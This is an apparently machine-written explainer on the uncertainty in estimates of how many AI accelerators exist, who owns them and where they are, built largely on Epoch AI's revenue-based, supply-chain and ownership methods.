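# Uncertainty in estimates of where the world's AI accelerators are

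## What does it mean to say where an accelerator is?

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend) also design their own. There are several reasons to want to know where these chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, and its officials can't enforce those restrictions without some idea of where chips end up. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) sets out measures to prevent smuggling. Governments that try to attract data centres as industrial policy want to know how much capacity their country has and who controls it. An international agreement to limit the training of AI models would need some way to tell who holds enough chips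 to break it. Anyone trying to cut off an AI system running without authorisation would first have to work out which machines could be running it.

No chipmaker or government publishes a register of accelerators, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes its data and methods, often including the code. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, sells its detailed estimates and publishes only parts of them. It has shown how fast production of Amazon's Trainium chips grew, but not how many were made. Omdia, a market-research firm, also keeps its models private, and its public figure of 1.3 million chips for Amazon in 2024 combines Trainium with an older line called Inferentia, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Epoch AI relies "significantly" on the public parts of the analysts' work, so readers can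 check its arithmetic but not always its inputs.

### Owner, host, user, home country, location

The owner of an accelerator is the company that controls it. The host runs the building and the servers it sits in, and the user is the company whose work it does. The chip's physical location may be outside the owner's home country. When a TPU in one of Google's own buildings in Iowa ranks results for Google Search, Google is the owner, host and user, and the chip is in Google's home country, the United States. For many other chips, the companies or countries differ.

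OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users, own very little of the hardware they run on. They rent it, mostly from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) built and owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites now lists Anthropic as its user. Ownership and use can also differ within a company. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but its laboratory Google DeepMind probably used less than half of that, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

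None of these terms is perfectly precise. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, because developers and outside investors sometimes own a share of a site that everyone associates with one technology company. The same capacity can also be rented more than once. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from neoclouds (newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) and then rents it to its own customers. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, it isn't obvious whether Microsoft or OpenAI is the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that this choice changes a developer's total by around 10–25%.

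### One chip, several countries

An accelerator can be linked to different countries through its location, its owner, its user and the owner of the data centre that houses it. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, operates data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rents Nvidia chips to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Thairath Online. At one Malaysian site its host was Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American investment firm Bain Capital, so that site was also linked to the United States. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reported that Bridge later replaced Megaspeed, which the US suspects of smuggling chips, with another cloud provider. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of smuggling.

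Here is how each kind of source would classify one chip in the Singaporean company's fleet.

| Kind of source | What it tracks | Where this chip lands |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's accounts | The sale to the first customer | With a server maker, possibly in none of these countries |
| Customs records | Goods crossing a border | Malaysia, perhaps by way of Singapore |
| Estimate of owners | The controlling company | Singapore, or an unnamed "Other" |
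| List of sites | Buildings | Malaysia, if the list includes the site |
| Estimate of users | Whose work the chip does | China, if the estimate includes the developer |
| Estimate of smuggling | Chips physically moved into China | Nowhere |

The first row reflects how the chips are sold. Nvidia supplies companies that build servers, and those companies sell to data-centre operators either directly or through intermediaries, as Fortune (2025) described in its coverage of a Singaporean fraud investigation. In the ownership row, Epoch AI's "China" category covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China but not chips those companies rent abroad. The site row is more promising because Epoch AI's list of data centres defines a site by its buildings and their shared hardware owner or operator. The list includes two campuses of the company DayOne in the Malaysian state of Johor. But a list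 of buildings might not show a change of tenant like the one at Bridge, after which the chips may have changed owners or been moved elsewhere.

This chip could therefore count as Chinese only in the user row, and the public data don't cover that case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, all American-owned. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also excludes the chip, because nobody moved it into China. US rules generally permit the rental, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening.

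Companies sometimes take their data to accelerators in another country instead of moving the accelerators. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, and Malaysia's government began checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The engineers reportedly rented about 300 Nvidia servers and appear to have broken no law, according to Asia Times. Alibaba and ByteDance also train models in Singapore and Malaysia on hardware owned by non-Chinese operators, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report. How much capacity Chinese firms rent this way is a separate and harder question.

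Disagreement between two kinds of source about the same company can be useful. Tom's Hardware reported that US officials became interested in Megaspeed partly because its chip imports didn't match the capacity of its disclosed data centres. For national totals, though, mixing the definitions just causes confusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of cumulative capacity at the end of 2025. A later estimate from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, based on customs records and domestic production, is that about 10% of the computing capacity since 2022 ended up in China. The lower figure counts chips by owner and excludes smuggled ones, while the higher figure counts them by location. They also cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't measure the error in either.

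### Counting in H100-equivalents

A raw count of chips says little, because one accelerator may do many times the work of another. Most estimates therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The formula is

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

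where the denominator is the H100's own peak rate at 8-bit precision. The rate has to be the "dense" one. Nvidia's data sheets usually quote a figure "with sparsity", a shortcut that most work can't use, and that figure is twice as high.

Amazon has built two large campuses for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. You et al. estimated that they held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, so that is roughly 870,000 H100e. The same number of Google's TPU v7 chips, at about 2.3 H100e each, would be about 3 million H100e.

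The ratio of computing capacity to chip count also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 148,000 of its older A100 chips in the first quarter of 2022, equivalent to only about 47,000 H100e. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, TPU shipments rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e. The word "chip" is also ambiguous, which can put a count off by a factor of two. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, an industry source that mentions 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, but a reader who took "chips" to mean superchips would count 100,000 GPUs.

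Totals also depend on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Most accelerators do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. A total in raw operations per second is therefore roughly half as large at 16 bits, the precision used, for instance, in the Federal Reserve's (2026) charts of AI clusters. A total in H100e mostly stays the same, because the H100's rate also halves.

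The exception is a chip that gains nothing from 8-bit arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 910C may be one, since it has a 16-bit rating of about 800 trillion operations per second but no published 8-bit rating. You et al. assume that its 8-bit rate is about double, so they count the roughly 600,000 units they attribute to 2025 as about 460,000 H100e. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate for chips with no 8-bit mode. If the 910C has none, the same units would count as only about 240,000 H100e.

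H100e measures performance on paper. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses it as a common standard but warns that a chip's usefulness also depends on memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore a reasonable unit for estimating how much hardware a place has, but is less suited to estimating what that hardware can do.

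### Produced, sold, delivered, installed, retired

Estimates also differ in when they count a chip. A chip is produced when it comes off the packaging line and sold when the chipmaker books the revenue. It is delivered when it reaches the company that will run it, installed when it is working in a data centre, and retired when its owner takes it out of service permanently. For most purposes, the relevant stock is the chips that someone could use on a given date.

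Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but most of its evidence is revenue, which a chipmaker books when it hands hardware to its immediate customer. That customer may be a server maker that still has weeks of assembly to do. The count excludes inventory that Nvidia hasn't sold. Shipments and reported sales can also differ. By autumn 2026 Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips, but Epoch AI pointed out that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales in its latest reported quarter, which ended in July.

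Installation adds a further delay. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, said in May 2025 that it began earning money from hardware about three months after delivery. By late 2025, it said this took weeks.

These delays matter a lot when the stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, the latest published world total in H100e, puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, based mostly on chipmakers' revenue. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, only about 16 million H100e were running on that date. If they take two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. Estimates of the world's accelerators at the end of 2025 can therefore differ by 40% even when they use the same sales figures. The total is also out of date, since the TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone equal a tenth of it.

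Chip retirement matters less for now. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, reasoning that recent sales far exceed older ones. Its figures support this: the stock tripled in 2025, so chips sold before that year made up about a third of the total by year-end. If owners had scrapped a quarter of those older chips, the total would have been about 8% lower.

### Intervals, simulations and coverage

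A careful estimate comes with a range, such as a 90% interval, which the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, a 5% chance of being too high and a 5% chance of being too low. For DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives a central figure of about 1.6 million H100e and a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The interval for SpaceXAI, whose few large sites are well documented, is narrower, from 551,000 to 700,000 H100e. A figure given without an interval is still uncertain, and usually lacks one because nobody has modelled the error.

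The ranges mostly come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the answer, and repeats this thousands of times. A simplified version of the estimate for AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling accelerators on the open market, shows how this works. You et al. put AMD's accelerator revenue in the first quarter of 2025 at $1.3–1.7 billion, and the price of one model, the MI300X, at $10,000–15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, dividing the lowest revenue by the highest price would give 87,000 chips, and dividing the highest revenue by the lowest price would give 170,000. But both inputs are rarely at these extremes together. If every value in each range is equally likely, the median result is 120,000 and 90% of results fall between about 96,000 and 153,000.

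The result is only as reliable as the input ranges. For Huawei's 2024 output, You and colleagues assumed about 400,000 Ascend 910B chips, in line with most analysts, and estimated an interval of 130,000–240,000 H100e for all of Huawei's chips that year. The Financial Times had reported 200,000 of the 910B. If that outlier was right, the true total was about 110,000 H100e, which is below the interval.

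Estimates for different companies also share some of their error. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, most of its customers also own more than estimated. So an overlap between two companies' uncertainty intervals doesn't show that the company with the lower estimate might own more.

Coverage is the share of the world's accelerator capacity that a list of sites or owners includes. Both the capacity at the listed sites and the capacity in the world are estimates. Epoch AI put the coverage of its data-centre list at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. That interval implies that between 21% and 70% of the world's capacity is at sites not on the list.

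## How many accelerators have been sold?

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, a figure that comes mostly from dividing revenue by chip prices. Chipmakers rarely say how many chips they shipped, so Epoch AI uses different evidence for each designer: revenue for Nvidia and AMD, a supplier's revenue for Google, a single statement from Amazon, an annual report for the Chinese designer Cambricon, and other analysts' estimates for Huawei. The count is therefore more reliable for some designers than for others.

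### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia's Data Center division sells all of its mainstream AI chips. The company splits the division's revenue into Networking, which covers cables and switches, and Compute, which covers GPUs, CPUs (general-purpose processors) and a little software and cloud rental. Compute has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Epoch AI takes the Compute figure, assumes that 95–99% of it is hardware, divides that among the generations of chip on sale, and then divides each generation's revenue by its average price:

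$$N_g = \frac{R \times h \times s_g}{p_g}$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of chips of generation $g$, $R$ is Compute revenue, $h$ is the hardware share, $s_g$ is the generation's share of hardware revenue, and $p_g$ is its average price.

Nvidia reports $R$, but the other inputs are estimates. It doesn't regularly break sales down by chip, so estimates of each chip's share come mostly from executives' remarks to investors. The main generations in recent years have been Hopper (the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (the B200 and the later B300, or "Blackwell Ultra"). Nvidia put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue. The next quarter, it described Blackwell as "nearly 70%" of Compute revenue. Remarks this specific leave only moderate room for error, but others are much vaguer.

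The quarter that ended in October 2025 shows how the price ranges affect the result. Compute revenue was $43.0 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Suppose that 97% of this was for hardware and all of that hardware was Blackwell, with two-thirds of the money going on B300s and one-third on B200s. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at $38,000–49,000 and a B200 at $33,000–42,000. The revenue then corresponds to about 1.0 million chips if both prices are in the middle of their ranges, 0.9 million if both are at the top, and 1.15 million if both are at the bottom. The true Blackwell count would be a little lower, because Nvidia was still selling some Hoppers.

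Prices are hard to estimate because reports of them cover different things. For a rack of 72 B200s, SemiAnalysis gives $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while HSBC gives $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack's price counts as Networking revenue, and another part goes to other manufacturers when they, rather than Nvidia, assemble the servers. After allowing for this, Epoch AI estimated $35,000–40,000 per GPU, then extended the range to $33,000–42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

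Compute revenue also includes CPUs that Nvidia sells without any GPU. Roach (2026) reported that Nvidia has shipped "hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers", which are built around the company's Grace CPU alone. If Nvidia had earned $10,000 from each of 300,000 such servers (both numbers are illustrative), a model that attributed the $3 billion to GPUs would count about 75,000 Blackwells that don't exist. This error is small for now but will grow if Nvidia sells more CPUs on their own.

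Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that about $20 billion of the company's revenue came from Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Estimates must now include this new generation, which requires a Rubin price. At $50,000 each, $20 billion would buy 400,000 chips, but at $70,000 it would buy only 286,000. Shilov also reported that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, so past prices may soon be a worse guide. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, a breakdown that helps show who bought the chips but not how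 many were sold.

Prices matter more when revenue grows much faster than shipments, as seems to have happened in 2026. TrendForce (2026), a market-research firm, forecast in April that Nvidia's shipments of high-end GPUs would grow by about 26% in 2026. Epoch AI later used Nvidia's share of the world's memory supply, instead of its revenue, to estimate a 31% rise, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. If these figures are roughly right, much of the revenue growth comes from more expensive chips, and dividing 2026 revenue by 2025 prices would greatly overestimate the number of chips sold.

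### What Nvidia's disclosure shows

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. He said the company had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion through October 2025, excluding China, an average of $25,000 each. But Epoch AI multiplied Nvidia's Compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share of sales and got about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would mean about 5 million chips, which Huang would be unlikely to round down to 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would mean 4.2 million, which fits the disclosed number of chips but not the disclosed revenue.

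Rounding and server parts could explain some of the $26 billion difference. So could the L40, a lower-grade chip whose sales Epoch AI rounds down to zero. However, one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2–3 billion for 2023, so it is unlikely to account for most of the gap. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to Blackwell or to the A100, Hopper's predecessor. It settled on average Hopper prices of about $31,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. With these prices, the model gives 4.3 million Hoppers.

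The match between 4.3 million and 4 million is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug in its code, which had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper count above the number Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. Using Nvidia's number to help set the prices is a reasonable way to get the best estimate, but it means the number is no longer an independent test of those prices.

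The model did worse on Blackwell, which is a better test. Huang's figure was 6 million, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell as separate GPUs, so the total was 3 million by the usual definition. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, which is 15% too low. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since 2.54 million chips would contain only about 5 million pieces of silicon. An average price about 15% lower would close it. That is plausible, because Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as part of a GB200 or GB300 system, and standalone Blackwells are slightly cheaper.

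The model's combined total for the two generations is 6.84 million, 2% below the 7 million in Nvidia's disclosure. The errors for each generation nearly cancel in the number of chips, but less so in computing capacity, because a Blackwell is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Even if each Blackwell is counted as only 2 H100e, the model is about 600,000 H100e too low.

This check covers a shrinking part of the stock. Nvidia's data-centre revenue between February 2022 and October 2025 was about $309 billion. The single quarter it reported in November 2026 brought in more than a third of that.

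### Google and AMD

Google has used most of its TPUs itself, so they can't be counted from its sales revenue. But it buys them through Broadcom, which does part of the chip design and arranges the manufacturing, and Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom executives said that about 65–70% of this came from custom accelerators, which implies $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported paying Broadcom about $1 billion that year, so Epoch AI assigns the remaining $7–7.5 billion to Google. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about $12 billion came from Google, assuming Google accounted for roughly 90% of Broadcom's custom-accelerator revenue.

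The price of a TPU isn't public either, so Epoch AI builds it up from a bill of materials. It adds together the cost of the logic die (the silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacks of memory chips placed next to the die), the advanced packaging that joins them, and smaller parts such as the circuit board. It then allows for Broadcom's profit:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{manufacturing cost}}{1 - \text{gross margin}}$$

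Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs $4,600–5,500 to make. If the cost is $5,000, a 50% margin gives a price of $10,000, and a 65% margin gives about $14,300. Broadcom's executives have only hinted at the margin, so the estimated number of chips sold can vary by more than 40% depending on the margin assumed. Epoch AI's median estimate of the v7's price is $12,000, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

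Epoch AI also has to assume which TPUs Broadcom was making at any time. A TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100, and a v7 costs almost three times as much. Google reveals little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, it responded to their feedback by assuming that production switches faster to new models, and it also revised the margins it assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated computing capacity rose by 36%. Google doesn't disclose TPU volumes, so there is no way to confirm that the new estimates are more accurate. The remaining uncertainty is large even for a single recent quarter. Epoch AI estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first quarter of 2026, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

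For AMD, the main difficulty is finding the accelerator revenue, because its data-centre revenue combines Instinct accelerators with EPYC CPUs. AMD has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from the MI300 line passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from product launches and remarks to investors. In the second quarter of 2025, new US export controls blocked AMD's main chip for China and demand for another model was weak, so Epoch AI estimates Instinct's share of data-centre revenue at 25% to 40%, or $0.8–1.3 billion. Prices add further uncertainty, as AMD's recent models range from about $10,000 to $30,000.

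### How far off was the Trainium2 estimate?

Amazon provides the clearest test of an estimate because Epoch AI published one before the company disclosed its own figure. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

Epoch AI had started from Amazon's two large campuses for Anthropic, which it estimated held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and then estimated how many were elsewhere. If the campus figures were right, the two sites held about three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, but with a total of 2.5 million they would have held only about 40%. The biggest error was therefore probably in the guess about chips at other sites. A more formal version of this reasoning in Epoch AI's documentation gives 1.9 million,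 with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. The true figure is just above the lower end of that interval.

Epoch AI explains that most of the intervals in its sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. An interval of that width around 2.5 million would have started at about 1.7 million, above the true number.

| Chips sold or delivered | Estimate | Company's figure | Error | Did the company's figure influence the estimate? |
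|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, through October 2025, excluding China | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high | Yes, through the assumed prices |
| Nvidia Blackwell, same period | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low | Apparently not |
| Amazon Trainium2, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high | No |

Three comparisons are too few to calculate a typical error. They suggest that an estimate based on reported revenue and well-documented prices can be accurate to within about 15%, while one scaled up from a few sites can be wrong by almost a factor of two. The company figures are also imprecise, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and Amazon gave its number five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests this adds about 10% to the uncertainty.

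Amazon's disclosure also doesn't cover its other chips. Estimates of its 2024 deliveries of older Trainium and Inferentia chips range from about 200,000 to 1 million. This uncertainty matters less because each of these chips has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing capacity. As of February 2026, Epoch AI left the newer Trainium3 out of its model for lack of evidence. A year earlier, the bank Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would produce about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025.

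Some errors come from bookkeeping. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its separate data on owners, which inflated the world total there by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The headline total can also change because more chips have been sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026, put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e. At least part of the later rise to 20 million reflects additional sales, since the Nvidia data behind the first figure stopped in October 2025.

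### Cambricon and Huawei

Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei but easier to count, because it reports units as well as revenue. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Some of these were small "edge" chips for use outside data centres, which Epoch AI removes in several steps:

1. From the growth rates in the annual report, it calculates that Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips in 2024 but produced only about 25,000.
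2. Analysts' estimates of 2024 shipments of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main accelerator, are also about 25,000. Epoch AI therefore treats the other 13,900 as edge chips.
3. Edge revenue in 2024 was 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan per chip.
4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

The second step is questionable because Cambricon's production figure also covers all its products. But this has little effect on the 2025 result. Even if Cambricon sold no edge chips that year, it sold at most 117,436 accelerators, or about 30,000 H100e at Epoch AI's estimate of 0.26 H100e per chip.

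For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department put output at 200,000 Ascend chips. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C, the more advanced model, and the research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

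Patel and colleagues support their figure with estimates of the parts available to Huawei. They report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and that SMIC, its Chinese manufacturer, was increasing output. China had also acquired about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, which was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

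Huawei could have made 805,000 chips with these stockpiles, though that doesn't prove it did. The lowest estimate, 200,000 chips, is hard to reconcile with them. Even if all of those chips were 910Cs, they would contain only 1.6 million stacks, so most of the memory would have sat unused while Chinese officials were asking the US to relax its controls on HBM. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. A teardown of a 910C found a TSMC die and Korean memory, as Epoch AI notes in a later analysis, so such a count would have missed many of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's total of about 800,000 seems the most plausible figure, though it depends heavily on SemiAnalysis.

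Estimates for 2026 show how a limit on one component can mislead. Writing in September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They estimated that Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000–300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million chips, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. It is made up as follows:

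| Source of memory | Estimated Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| Remaining HBM stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The two analyses nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can support. They differ most on a new Huawei chip, the Ascend 950PR, which appears to use slower and more widely available memory. The smuggling figures are the least reliable. Epoch AI derives them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming the excess came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result "highly speculative". The 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e in computing capacity, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year.

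### Checking sales against the supply of parts

The supply of parts also provides a check on the non-Chinese estimates. Almost all high-end accelerators need HBM and an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, which TSMC performs. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of both and compares them with the amounts its estimated chip sales would have required.

TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity. Industry reports put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many packages) a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI assumes steady growth between the two dates. For HBM, it uses an estimate from the memory maker Micron that the market was worth $35 billion in 2025. It then adds the chips that companies had made but not sold to those in its sales data, and multiplies by the packaging and memory in each chip. By this calculation, Nvidia, Google, AMD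 and Amazon used about 87% of CoWoS capacity and 90% of HBM in 2025. They used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity, so the supply of logic dies doesn't set a useful limit.

This shows how much too low the sales estimates could be, but it isn't an independent count, because the number of chips comes from those same estimates. If the supply figures are right, the four companies together couldn't have made more than about 11–15% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, unless they used less memory or packaging per chip. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from the Nvidia model fit within this limit. They would need roughly $1.3–2.0 billion of HBM at $15 per gigabyte, and the four companies left about $3.5 billion of the 2025 supply unused.

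The check is much worse at catching estimates that are too high. Epoch AI initially counted 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon didn't have. Those chips would have used about $1.6 billion of HBM, less than 5% of the 2025 market. Removing them would leave more memory unaccounted for in Epoch AI's estimate, and that gap can also reflect purchases by other designers, idle capacity, or errors in the supply figures.

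Outside estimates of packaging demand agree closely with Epoch AI's for Nvidia and less closely for other companies. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with 187,000 in Epoch AI's model. For Google's chips that year, Epoch AI estimates 51,000 wafers, while JP Morgan gives 70,000 for Broadcom. Broadcom's total may include chips for Meta, but JP Morgan hasn't published its method, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

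Supply data can also show chips and stockpiles that sales figures leave out. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses. Counting them would add roughly 3.5% to the cumulative total, since an H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the world's HBM supply went somewhere other than the four American designers, probably in large part because Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US controls took effect. The share fell to 15% in the following quarter.

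### Chips left out of the count

The sales estimates leave out several kinds of accelerator. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips. Microsoft has its own chip, Maia, but little about it is public. Intel sells Gaudi accelerators. Start-ups such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova also make accelerators, as do several Chinese companies that Epoch AI mentions, including Baidu and Alibaba.

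Epoch AI believes the families it doesn't track probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It bases this on company-by-company research, which it calls "relatively limited and shallow" in most cases, and on industry estimates of where HBM and CoWoS capacity goes. It also argues that people in the industry would be talking about any other designer whose chips had reached the scale of AMD's or of Trainium.

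The available numbers suggest that Intel's and Meta's chips would add little to the total. Intel hoped to sell 200,000–250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100. Those sales would have added at most 2.5% to the more than 10 million H100e that the tracked companies sold that year. Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025, so it probably sold fewer than it hoped. Most of Meta's chips are older models with a small fraction of an H100's capacity. If Meta had 500,000 of them at a fifth of an H100 each, they would equal 100,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the cumulative total.

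The count also excludes Nvidia's gaming, workstation and car chips. Some of these can run or train small AI models, but data-centre products made up about 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

The 10% limit is less certain for 2026 than for 2025. It is based partly on how little HBM was left for other designers, but Huawei's 950PR suggests that a company can make many accelerators without HBM.

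## Which companies own them?

Researchers estimate who owns the world's accelerators by starting with the number sold and working out who bought them. This is simple for chips that a cloud company designs for its own use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns every Trainium chip to Amazon and, up to the end of 2025, every TPU to Google. Nvidia's chips are much harder to assign because Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's capacity, doesn't publish its customers' purchases. Epoch AI estimates the purchases of the five largest US hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle) as shares of Nvidia's revenue, and uses other evidence for CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and China. It puts the rest in a category called "Other".

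### The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's executives often tell investors what share of data-centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud customers. The share is usually about half, but the group it covers has changed. Until 2025 they mostly spoke of "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026 they gave a share for "hyperscalers", which Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said meant the top five. Epoch AI infers that Meta was the fifth.

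In May 2026, Nvidia began reporting these sales in dollars. Nvidia (2026) defined "Hyperscale" as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. All other data-centre customers, including neoclouds, fall under "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise". Nvidia also recalculated earlier quarters, so readers can check the old remarks. In August, Nvidia revised the figures after moving one unnamed company into Hyperscale.

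| Quarter ending | Nvidia's remark at the time | Hyperscale share, May 2026 figures | Hyperscale share, August 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud providers, about 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | Large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Top five, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |

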